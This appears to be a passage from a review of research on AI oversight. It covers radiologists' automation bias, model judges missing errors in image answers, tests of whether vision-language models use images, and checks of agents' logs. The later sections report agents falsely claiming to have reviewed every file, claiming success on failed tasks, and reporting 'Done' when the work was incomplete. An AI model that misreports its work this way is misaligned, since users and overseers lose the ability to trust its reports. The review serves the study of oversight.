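Mammograms offer a clearer test of deference, because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image and reading such images is the radiologist's job. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

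| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes and adds that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a trial with only correct suggestions wouldn't have shown which radiologists could catch a mistake. Across the 40 later mammograms, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 62%, 64% and 71%, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

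The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The radiologists also received a suggestion for every reading, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes they would have made anyway.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) later tested a real product in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. In half the scans, the software had marked a healthy blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these vessels as certainly healthy without the marks, but only 23.3% with them. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, which wasn't a significant change, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%.

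Experience therefore protected readers fully in this study but only partly in the mammography experiment. With three readers at each level, this difference could be due to chance or to how convincing the false alarms were. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a radiography study, also found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy more among students (9.6%) than among qualified radiographers (4.3%), although AI feedback as a whole helped both groups.

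Evaluators may also notice a mistake and leave it in place. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts' average agreement score was lower for the wrong ratings (2.73) than for the right ones (3.85). But they revised only 21% of the wrong ratings, hardly more than the 17% of right ones. A developer who collected only the final ratings would lose most of what the experts had noticed.

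Some people have reasons to defer to an AI that are unrelated to the evidence. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences.

### Model evaluators that overlook what the image shows

Vision-language models now do much of this checking, and researchers can test how well they do it by planting errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) collected good answers to 600 prompts about images and made small changes to the answers. Human annotators confirmed that 1,253 of the changed answers contained an error and should score lower. They classed another 473 changes, such as paraphrases, as harmless.

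Four evaluators (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B) then judged the answers with access to the image. They scored one answer at a time, chose between the original and the changed answer, or scored the changed answer using the original as a reference. The table shows how often a change did not affect the verdict. The ranges cover all four models and several styles of prompt.

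| Method | No difference when the change was an error | No difference when the change was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one answer | 25% to 48% | 26% to 50% |
| Choosing between two answers | 12% to 23% | 12% to 23% |
| Scoring against a reference | 15% to 22% | 17% to 26% |

A perfect evaluator would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues recommend having the evaluator choose between two answers, because this method missed the fewest errors. The second column makes that recommendation less convincing, because evaluators that rarely missed an error also rarely treated two equally good answers as equal. When Gemini scored single answers with the simplest prompt, its score changed for 68% of the errors and 57% of the harmless edits, so a change in score was only weak evidence of an error.

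When scoring single answers, the evaluators had most trouble with errors about visible details and context. Examples include calling a Dalmatian a Labrador, placing a book on a table when it is underneath, adding a statue to a park, and describing the oil lamps at a Diwali celebration as candles. The image is enough to reveal most of these errors, and a person could probably spot them at a glance. The evaluators caught such errors much more easily when they saw the correct answer alongside the wrong one, but an evaluator checking a new answer doesn't have a correct version to compare it with.

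Giving the evaluators more time to reason didn't reliably help, and when they chose between two answers, it generally made their choices worse. Like the experts who reviewed the teaching videos, they sometimes wrote in their explanation that an answer had an error but didn't lower its score. Gemini did best at choosing between answers, but it may have had an advantage because it had written both the original answers and the errors.

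If an evaluator doesn't detect that the statue is missing, it can't discourage a model from inventing one during training. Sun and colleagues had this problem with their first reward model.

### Pointing evaluators to possible errors

Elasky and colleagues' critics helped model judges by pointing to something the judges could check. A critique might help a hurried or inexpert person in the same way. Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024 did early work on model-written critiques. According to Wen and colleagues, the 2022 study tested its method on subtle, misleading errors, but most work on assisting evaluators has not.

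Huang and colleagues gave their specialists this kind of help through AI agents that checked the same claims. Whenever an agent disagreed with a specialist, it had to supply evidence and an explanation, and the specialist then decided whether to change the verdict. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of test claims in the first round.

| Specialist at first | Agent | Test claims | Specialist right after the review |
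|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, above the agent's own accuracy of about 73%. They accepted four in five of the corrections they needed and resisted about the same share of the agent's mistakes, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had judged wrongly, because a critic that makes the same mistake as the evaluator gives the evaluator no reason to look again.

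Two more rounds with stronger agents raised accuracy to 85.3% and then 90.9%. Some of this gain may have come from checking the claims again, since no group did so without an agent. The help was still efficient, because all three rounds together took about a third of the specialists' total time and the original unaided check took the rest.

The agents' wrong challenges misled the specialists on four claims, or 2.8% of the total. That figure probably understates the harm false alarms would do in ordinary use. Most of the test claims contained a planted error, so even a critic that objected to everything would usually have been right. In a report where most claims are true, the same critic would waste much of the evaluator's time and might persuade them to reject correct statements.

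The aneurysm software gives a better idea of this trade-off, because its marks work like critiques that point to a place in an image. With the marks, inexperienced readers found all the aneurysms, up from 69%. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though the sample was too small for this drop to be statistically significant. Very experienced readers had little room to improve at finding aneurysms and didn't get worse at clearing healthy patients. All three groups read the scans faster. Kim, Schramm and colleagues chose scans to include correct marks and false alarms, so we can learn little from their results about what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many readers weren't worried about misses, because they assumed the manufacturer had designed the product to miss very few aneurysms.

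Help that only suggests what to investigate may not be enough. In the experiment with online research, half the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Experts thought at least one question for each wrong answer would probably lead a non-expert in the right direction. The freelancers who received the questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Huang and colleagues' agents, by contrast, stated what was wrong and supplied evidence, and their readers were specialists. Either difference could explain why the agents' help worked and the questions didn't.

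Recchia and colleagues had more success with opposing arguments in a separate experiment, in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 without any outside source. Those who first read an argument for each answer were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

An evaluator with access to the source can check an answer or critique that they would otherwise have to take on trust. But they may still lack the time or knowledge to check it, or the willingness to overrule the AI. If the evaluator is itself a model, it may fail to detect what is in an image it has been given.

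## Testing whether an answer came from the image

An evaluator who catches every error in an answer still doesn't know how the model reached it. In *Trust but Verify*, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues showed GPT-4o a photograph of a pocket watch that read 8:30 and asked for the time. GPT-4o answered that it was about 10:10. Advertisers usually set watches to about 10:10, so the model may have given the most common answer instead of reading the hands. If the watch had shown 10:10, a rater with the photograph would have marked the answer correct and so rewarded a guess.

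Guessing pays well when most images are typical. Suppose a model learns from photographs in which 95% of the bananas are yellow and the rest are green. If it always answers "yellow", it is right 95% of the time without using a single photograph. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a formula for this in models that learn from example answers. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) than the best model overall, and the difference is

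I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference is the information that the image adds to the question. In the banana example it is about 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if half the bananas were green. Training therefore gives the model little reason to look, and a model that doesn't look gets every green banana wrong.

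### Taking the image away

One test is to ask a question with its image, then again with a blank image or none, and compare the answers. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about images to frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that benchmark testers often use, most did so at least 90% of the time.

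Asadi and colleagues also ran four frontier models on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Part of that is luck, since a model that normally scores 80% on yes/no questions would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random. But luck can't explain why a small text-only model they trained on questions about chest X-rays beat both the frontier models and human radiologists on new questions. The wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers.

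A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model ignored its image, so comparing answers with and without the image is only an indirect test. Asadi and colleagues came closer to a direct test by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On the remaining questions from MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark, the models scored 67% to 73% with the images, so the images helped. On the remaining microscopy questions they scored 15% to 23%, about the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

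### Showing the wrong image

A blank image is an unusual input, and a model may react to that alone. A wrong image of the right kind is less conspicuous. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked medical questions with the right image, with a plain grey square, and with an image picked at random from the same benchmark. Their simplest measure, the visual reliance score, is

accuracy with the right image − accuracy with a mismatched image.

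A model that never uses the images gives the same answers both times and scores 0. If the right image raises accuracy by 25 percentage points, the score is 0.25.

The test compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. Two had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to medical questions, one on text-only questions and the other on questions about images. The table shows the results for 100 questions about pathology images.

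| Version | Right image | Grey square | Wrong image | Score | Answers that changed with the wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 48% | 62% | 0.00 | 42% |
| Trained on text | 56% | 52% | 65% | −0.09 | 46% |
| Trained on images | 60% | 48% | 56% | 0.04 | 32% |

For the version trained on text, the score is 0.56 − 0.65 = −0.09. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary of the paper, concludes that the actual image had become a distraction. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.05, which includes zero. With about 900 questions, the interval would be a third as wide, and a score of −0.09 would be convincing. The result does show that the right image gave this version no detectable advantage.

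A score near zero doesn't mean the model ignored the images either. The version trained on text changed its answer on 46 of the 100 questions when it got the wrong image. Some changes made a right answer wrong and others made a wrong answer right, so their effects on the score largely cancelled out. Zafar and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how often answers change. That figure can also mislead, because the correct answer is sometimes the same for both images, as when "Is the liver normal?" is asked about two healthy patients.

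The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On a set of radiology questions, training on images raised the reliance score from 0.09 to 0.17 but lowered the share of changed answers from 43% to 29%. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the model had learned better shortcuts from the text. But the text was identical with both images, so text shortcuts alone could produce a positive score only by chance.

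In 38% to 43% of responses, depending on the version, a model made a claim about what the image showed but gave the same final answer with the wrong image as with the correct one. In one example from the summary, the version trained on text received a chest X-ray with a question about the liver. Its response stated that a chest X-ray isn't suited to judging the liver, then described the liver as normal.

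A model given the wrong image should point out the problem. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to do this by showing them each question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. Before training, the models treated 45% to 88% of the invalid images as valid. Afterwards they did so for 3% to 18%, mostly with wrong images from the same field. The training also made models decline some questions with valid images. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model, so this side effect is hard to predict.

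### Changing one detail

If the wrong image is chosen at random, the question may have no correct answer. Researchers avoid this by altering one detail of the original image, so they know how the answer should change. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of recoloured everyday objects, including a blue strawberry and an orange elephant. It asks models what colour the strawberry in the picture is and, separately, what colour strawberries usually are. A model that answers "blue" and then "red" can distinguish the colour in the picture from the usual colour.

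Models don't always answer from the image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), a large share of the wrong answers about altered images described how the object normally looks. Showing the original next to the altered version helped when the change was easy to compare, such as a different number of objects, but in several subject areas the models still often answered according to how the object normally looks. Raters who mostly see ordinary photographs would rarely discover that models do this.

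Another variant covers the part of the image relevant to the question. Covering any part can disturb a model, so *Evidence-RL* (2026) also covers similar but irrelevant regions. If the model's support for its answer falls more when the relevant region is covered than when an irrelevant one is, the answer probably depended on the relevant region. The training reward includes both this difference and correctness, so a lucky guess gets a smaller reward than a correct answer that depends on the evidence.

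### What a marked region proves

A model can also draw a box around the part of the image that supports its answer. If the answer is that there are three mugs on the counter, the box shows the rater where to count. This saves time and makes some errors easier to spot, but the model may have drawn the box after reaching the answer.

Some systems are designed to locate the visual evidence after the answer is known. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) first decides whether an image supports a claim, and a separate program then finds a region to match the written justification, so the region can't affect the verdict. To prepare training data, *Faithful-MR1* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Flash the image, the question and the correct answer, and asks it to mark the evidence. A model that already has the answer can mark a plausible region, so a good region doesn't prove that the model found the answer by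 looking there.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, that zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. The researchers replaced each close-up with a different part of the picture and let the model finish. On V\* Bench, which asks about small details in large images, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner. Inserting mistakes into the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.1 and 8.2 points, respectively. The models still had the full image and may have found the answer there, but they evidently didn't need the close-ups they had shown to support their answers.

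Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded models for zooming in but not for choosing the right place. They added a bonus only for responses whose close-ups alone let a separate model answer the question. The bonus is larger for smaller close-ups, since otherwise a model could earn it by selecting the whole picture. On V\* Bench, 76% of responses had close-ups that were enough to answer the question, up from 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. Yet swapping the close-ups still lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, which suggests that a close-up can give a rater good evidence for an answer even if the model didn't rely on it.

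Other systems depend heavily on the regions they select. *Visual Scaffolding* (2026) replaced a model's selected visual content with content from elsewhere in the same image, and accuracy on a counting task fell from 55% to 2%. The model still had the original image, so the drop shows that it was using its selections. Each system therefore has to be tested to see whether its markers reflect its reasoning.

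*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on more recent models, with 1,200 problems. The models could ask a drawing program to highlight objects, add lines or crop the image. The program returned its normal result in one condition and a misleading picture in another.

| Model | Written reasoning only | Normal drawings | Misleading drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
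| o3 | 43.5% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

The misleading drawings changed 33% to 54% of answers, depending on the model, which is a larger effect than the small drops in the last column suggest. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The normal drawings barely helped o3 and made the other three models less accurate, partly because the drawing program often failed to carry out the request properly. These models respond to marked-up images, but that doesn't make the marks reliable evidence.

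### Checking each step of the reasoning

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an evaluator more to compare with the image. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to separate descriptions of the image from logical steps and check each description against the image. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of descriptions that the image doesn't support. A model can have a high rate and still answer correctly, for example by describing objects that aren't there and then choosing the right option.

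The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had a correlation with human annotators of 0.93 on which sentences described the image and 0.69 on whether those descriptions were accurate. Uppaal and colleagues then used another model to detect unfaithful statements and had the original model rewrite them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, one small model's rate of unfaithful statements on a perception benchmark fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and the accuracy of its final answers rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. The detector and the judge that measured the rate of unfaithful statements were both Claude models, so they may have missed the same errors. When the small model had to detect its own errors, the rate fell only to 6.5%.

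Accurate reasoning steps don't prove that the answer came from them, because a model can reach an answer before describing the image. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, by Moll, Graf and colleagues, reports that answer accuracy and explanation quality don't always go together, and that hints in the text changed explanations more than hints in the image did.

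*Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) shows that some models do little to check their reasoning against the image. The researchers inserted one false sentence, such as a wrong colour for a cap, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue with the image still available. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly without the false sentence. On photographs of everyday scenes, ten open models still gave the right answer 50% of the time on average, with a range of 16% to 84%. A neutral sentence in the same position left accuracy at 94%, so the interruption itself did little harm.

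When a written description replaced the photograph, the average recovery rate rose to 86%. The models could therefore correct a false statement, but did so much less often when the evidence was visual. They recovered only 47.5% of the time on questions they had originally answered with near certainty, so uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain the difference. Models that accepted the false sentence still directed attention to the right object, so a map of their attention wouldn't have revealed the problem. Training on examples of successful recovery taught models to check, even when the researchers worded the false claim in a new way.

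### Running a program against a record of the scene

Prabhu and colleagues wanted a check that relied less on a model judge's opinion. They took human-written captions, averaging 136 words, and turned each into a scene graph, a structured record of objects, their properties and their relationships. The record for a picture of puppies might list four puppies and give their breed as labradoodle. GPT-4o then wrote questions and answers about each scene, along with short programs to look up the answers in the record. The researchers discarded any question whose program failed or returned a different answer, and further filtering left about 10,600 questions.

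The scoring method converts a model's response into the same kind of entries. Helpfulness is the share of the expected entries that the response contains. Truthfulness is the share of the response's entries that match the record or that a separate vision model can confirm from the image. GPT-4o scored 57.9% for helpfulness and 85.7% for truthfulness, while the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.5% and 87.3%. LLaVA-1.5 made fewer false claims partly because it said less.

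These scores correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness, while none of the three model judges exceeded 0.58 for helpfulness or 0.32 for truthfulness. But even a detailed caption leaves things out, and using the record alone underestimated truthfulness by 15%. Adding the vision model led to an 11% overestimate.

A scene record can confirm that an answer is true but, like a human rater, it can't show where the answer came from. It could make tests with altered images easier to score, because a researcher who recolours the strawberry can update its colour in the record. The scoring would need to be stricter about small differences, since GPT-4o's wrong reading of the pocket watch still received 74% for helpfulness and 75% for truthfulness.

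## Overseeing agents whose work happens out of view

An AI agent can spend an hour browsing the web, editing files and running programs, then send its user a short summary of what it did. The evidence for that summary is in the web pages, the changed files and the log of the agent's actions. A user who doesn't open them is judging the summary without seeing the evidence for it.

### Reports that the record contradicts

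In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. They compared each final report with the log, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, it explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files.

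The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so such claims would probably be less common on easier work.

A report can also mislead even when most of it is true. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the change its user wanted was still missing.

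Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared the closing messages of simulated customer-service agents with the final state of the database. When agents failed at airline or retail tasks, they claimed success 45% to 47% of the time. For telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system independently, the figure was 3%. This suggests that independent checks help, but telecom was the only setting that had them, and it differed in other ways too. Most runs succeeded, so false claims of success made up about 6% of all 9,876 runs.

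### What each kind of record adds

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested the same model judge with and without the log of each run. A script handled refund requests correctly at a simulated support desk, and a program then introduced one fault into some of the runs, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw either only the request and final reply or every step.

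Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the replies were identical. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of correct runs flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged. For these faults, the difference was 0 when the judge saw only the reply and 1, the maximum, when it saw every step and was told to check each one. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the difference was 0.69, so the instructions mattered as well as the evidence.

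The log didn't help with every fault. In 50 runs, the program added an invented statement to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. The judge with the full log missed 41 of these statements, often after confirming that the agent had followed the procedure.

Results were also less favourable when a real model ran the support desk. An automatic checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs. The judge with only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, while the judge with the log flagged 6. The judge with only the reply also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checker, compared with 4 for the judge with the log. The sample is small and the checker misses some faults, but the advantage of seeing the log depends on which mistakes agents make.

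Other researchers have compared complete verification systems for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, ran three systems on the same model, GPT-5.2, and compared their verdicts with human labels. *VeriCUA* (2026) compares a vision-language judge with two systems that generate checks, one of which inspects the application before writing its checks. The table gives Rosset and colleagues' results on 106 web tasks and *VeriCUA*'s results on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The false positive rate is the share of failed or faulty runs that the evaluator accepted.

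| Study | Evaluator's evidence or method | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi | Request and final reply | 63% | 39% |
| Mohammadi | Every step | 89% | 14% |
| Rosset and colleagues | Screenshots and final answer | 74% | 28% |
| Rosset and colleagues | Selected screenshots and action log | 74% | 26% |
| Rosset and colleagues | Screenshots selected for each requirement, action log and final answer | 88% | 8% |
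| *VeriCUA* | Vision-language judge | 73% | 28% |
| *VeriCUA* | Automatically generated checks | 76% | 26% |
| *VeriCUA* | Checks written after inspecting the application | 80% | 14% |

The rows can be compared only within the same study. In Mohammadi's, three-quarters of the runs were faulty, so a judge that rejected every run would have been 75% accurate.

In each study, the evaluator with the fullest evidence accepted the fewest failures, but in the last two studies the systems also differed in design. The best system from Rosset and colleagues breaks a task into requirements and looks for screenshots relevant to each. It also rejected 31% of the runs that people had labelled successful. The *VeriCUA* system gave no verdict on 22% of the OSWorld runs. Counting those runs as rejected can't add false positives, but it can mean rejecting good work.

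In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents and tested a GPT-4o mini judge, varying only what it saw of the final page. The judge's precision, the share of runs it approved that the experts also counted as successes, was 60.7% with neither a screenshot nor the page's text structure, 61.5% with the text structure, 64.5% with the screenshot and 62.1% with both. These differences are small, and none of the 12 judges they tested exceeded 70% precision.

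One reason is that judges believed the agent's own account. In one run, a user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed.

A log can be incomplete or wrong. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gave agents tool messages that left out an important disclosure. Verifiers that saw the same messages accepted the agents' unsupported claims, and mostly reversed their verdicts when they saw the fuller version. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent submitted a product return and received a forged confirmation from the test environment. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Someone reading the log would have seen the same confirmation, and would have had to check the order page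 to discover the failure.

Advani also found that model judges made poor use of transcripts. Judges were scored on the chance that they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, with 0.5 equal to random guessing. With the full conversation, the best of five judges scored 0.58. Removing the agent's closing message raised that judge's score to 0.64, the highest for any judge in the study, presumably because confident wording no longer misled it. A simple program trained on word patterns scored 0.83, though its score dropped to about 0.7 when it moved between airline and retail tasks.

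The paper's more striking comparison is misleading. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the program found 72% of false successes and the judge found 13%. But the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test runs and only 7% of the program's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could therefore have found only about 22% of the false successes.

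### People checking agents' work

Experiments with people have mostly varied how the record looks, not which records people receive. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people first used a web agent that showed its plan, actions and screenshots. Participants working with the agent got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

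The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed errors. The sample was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

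In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty programs. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail visibly, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, and they remained confident in their judgment. Some ran general tests that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

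Annotators in the study by Rosset and colleagues could see the agent's complete run but still overlooked failures. After they saw the automated verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after the verifier's reasoning showed something they had missed.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Besides reviewing their agents' work at the end, the developers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agents and watched them work.

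### Many quick checks or a few full ones

An overseer with a fixed budget has to choose between checking many runs superficially and checking a few thoroughly. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose nine people each spend three minutes on an agent's summary, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least five are right is

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9−*k*), summed from *k* = 5 to 9,

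where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. This comes to about 90%. A single 27-minute review of the full record would have to be right more than 90% of the time to do better.

Now suppose that in one run in five, the decisive evidence is in a file none of the nine raters can see, and its absence leads them all to the same wrong verdict. If each rater is right 87.5% of the time on the other runs, each is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is nearly always right on those other runs, but it is wrong whenever the evidence is hidden, so it is right only about 80% of the time overall. Adding raters can't raise that above 80%. A full review that is right 85% of the time would now be the better choice.

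Model judges often share mistakes even when missing evidence isn't the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, far more than independent errors would produce. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

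Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the same choice for training data. They trained a model to classify text using accurate labels, at a notional $1 each, and less reliable labels from a much smaller model, at $0.10 each. The best mix of the two depended on the budget.

- Up to about $64, it was best to buy only cheap labels.
- From about $256 to $512, it was best to buy a mixture, training on the cheap labels first and the accurate ones afterwards.
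- Above about $1,000, it was best to spend all or nearly all of the money on accurate labels.

Cheap labels improved the model even though many were wrong. In one set of results, spending $257 on a mixture of cheap and accurate labels gave 77% accuracy. About nine in ten of the labels were cheap, but roughly half the money went on accurate ones.

These thresholds don't carry over directly to overseeing agents, because the cheap labels came from a weaker model that could read the whole question, not from a rater with a partial view. Lang and colleagues' theory of hidden errors implies that buying more labels from such a rater can reinforce the same mistake, so accurate labels may be worth buying at a smaller budget.

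Full reviews can also correct an estimate based on cheap ones. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) develops ways to divide a budget between a cheap, inaccurate rater and an expensive, accurate one. To illustrate the basic correction, suppose a cheap check approves 80% of 1,000 runs. An overseer fully reviews 100 of them at random and finds that the cheap check approved 80 of these, but only 65 of the 100 succeeded. The corrected estimate of the overall success rate is 80% minus 15 points, or 65%. The correction works even if the cheap check is consistently misled, but it doesn't show which of the unreviewed runs failed.

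The right number of full reviews depends on how much full reviews and cheap checks cost, and on how good the cheap checks are. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), costly labels for 5% of the data were enough to rank systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling all the data that way. Getting the most precise estimate for the money would have required costly labels for about 17% of the data.

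### Practical measures and their costs

Every later check depends on keeping the records. Without them, an overseer is like the doctor who has a transcript but no recording. Software that the agent can't edit should write the log, and it should save the resulting files as well as the agent's messages. Storage is usually cheap, but keeping logs can compromise privacy. For example, an agent that manages someone's email will record messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. Restricting access and deleting logs after a set period reduce the risk, though early deletion also removes evidence of problems that are discovered late. A program can do some checks without a person reading the log, such as listing the files an agent never opened, as Smyth and colleagues' program did.

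Showing the overseer only the decisive part of an agent's run saves review time and exposes less private material. At ten seconds per screenshot, reviewing 200 screenshots takes over half an hour, while reviewing four well-chosen ones takes less than a minute. The main drawback is that someone or something has to choose the excerpt, and even a genuine excerpt can mislead, as verified quotes can. The overseer should therefore be able to open the rest of the record, and the agent shouldn't be the only one choosing the excerpt.

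Auditing a random sample of runs in full catches failures that don't appear in any summary or excerpt, provided the record contains them and the auditor recognises them. It works best for common failures. If 10% of runs hide a failure, 29 audits give a 95% chance of including at least one. If 2% do, the same chance requires 149 audits, or about 75 hours at half an hour each. Audits can also change what training rewards. If auditors check one run in ten and always find a hidden failure, the penalty has to exceed 15 points to outweigh the 1.5-point gain from hiding errors in the first software-installation example. Each audit exposes one user's complete record, so an organisation has to decide who may read it and whether users should know.

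Overseers can also choose outputs they can test directly. Looking up an order's status takes seconds and doesn't require trusting the agent's report. More complex tests take expert time to write and can reject good work. In Lù and colleagues' study, the benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any model judge's, but they passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts counted as successes. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent wrote a full sentence instead of just "Acadia National Park".

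Tests also can't catch errors in work they don't cover. In another case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent had to add the same indexes to several kinds of database table. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for some tables. Other work, such as a market survey or research summary, leaves no system state to test, so someone still has to compare it with the sources.
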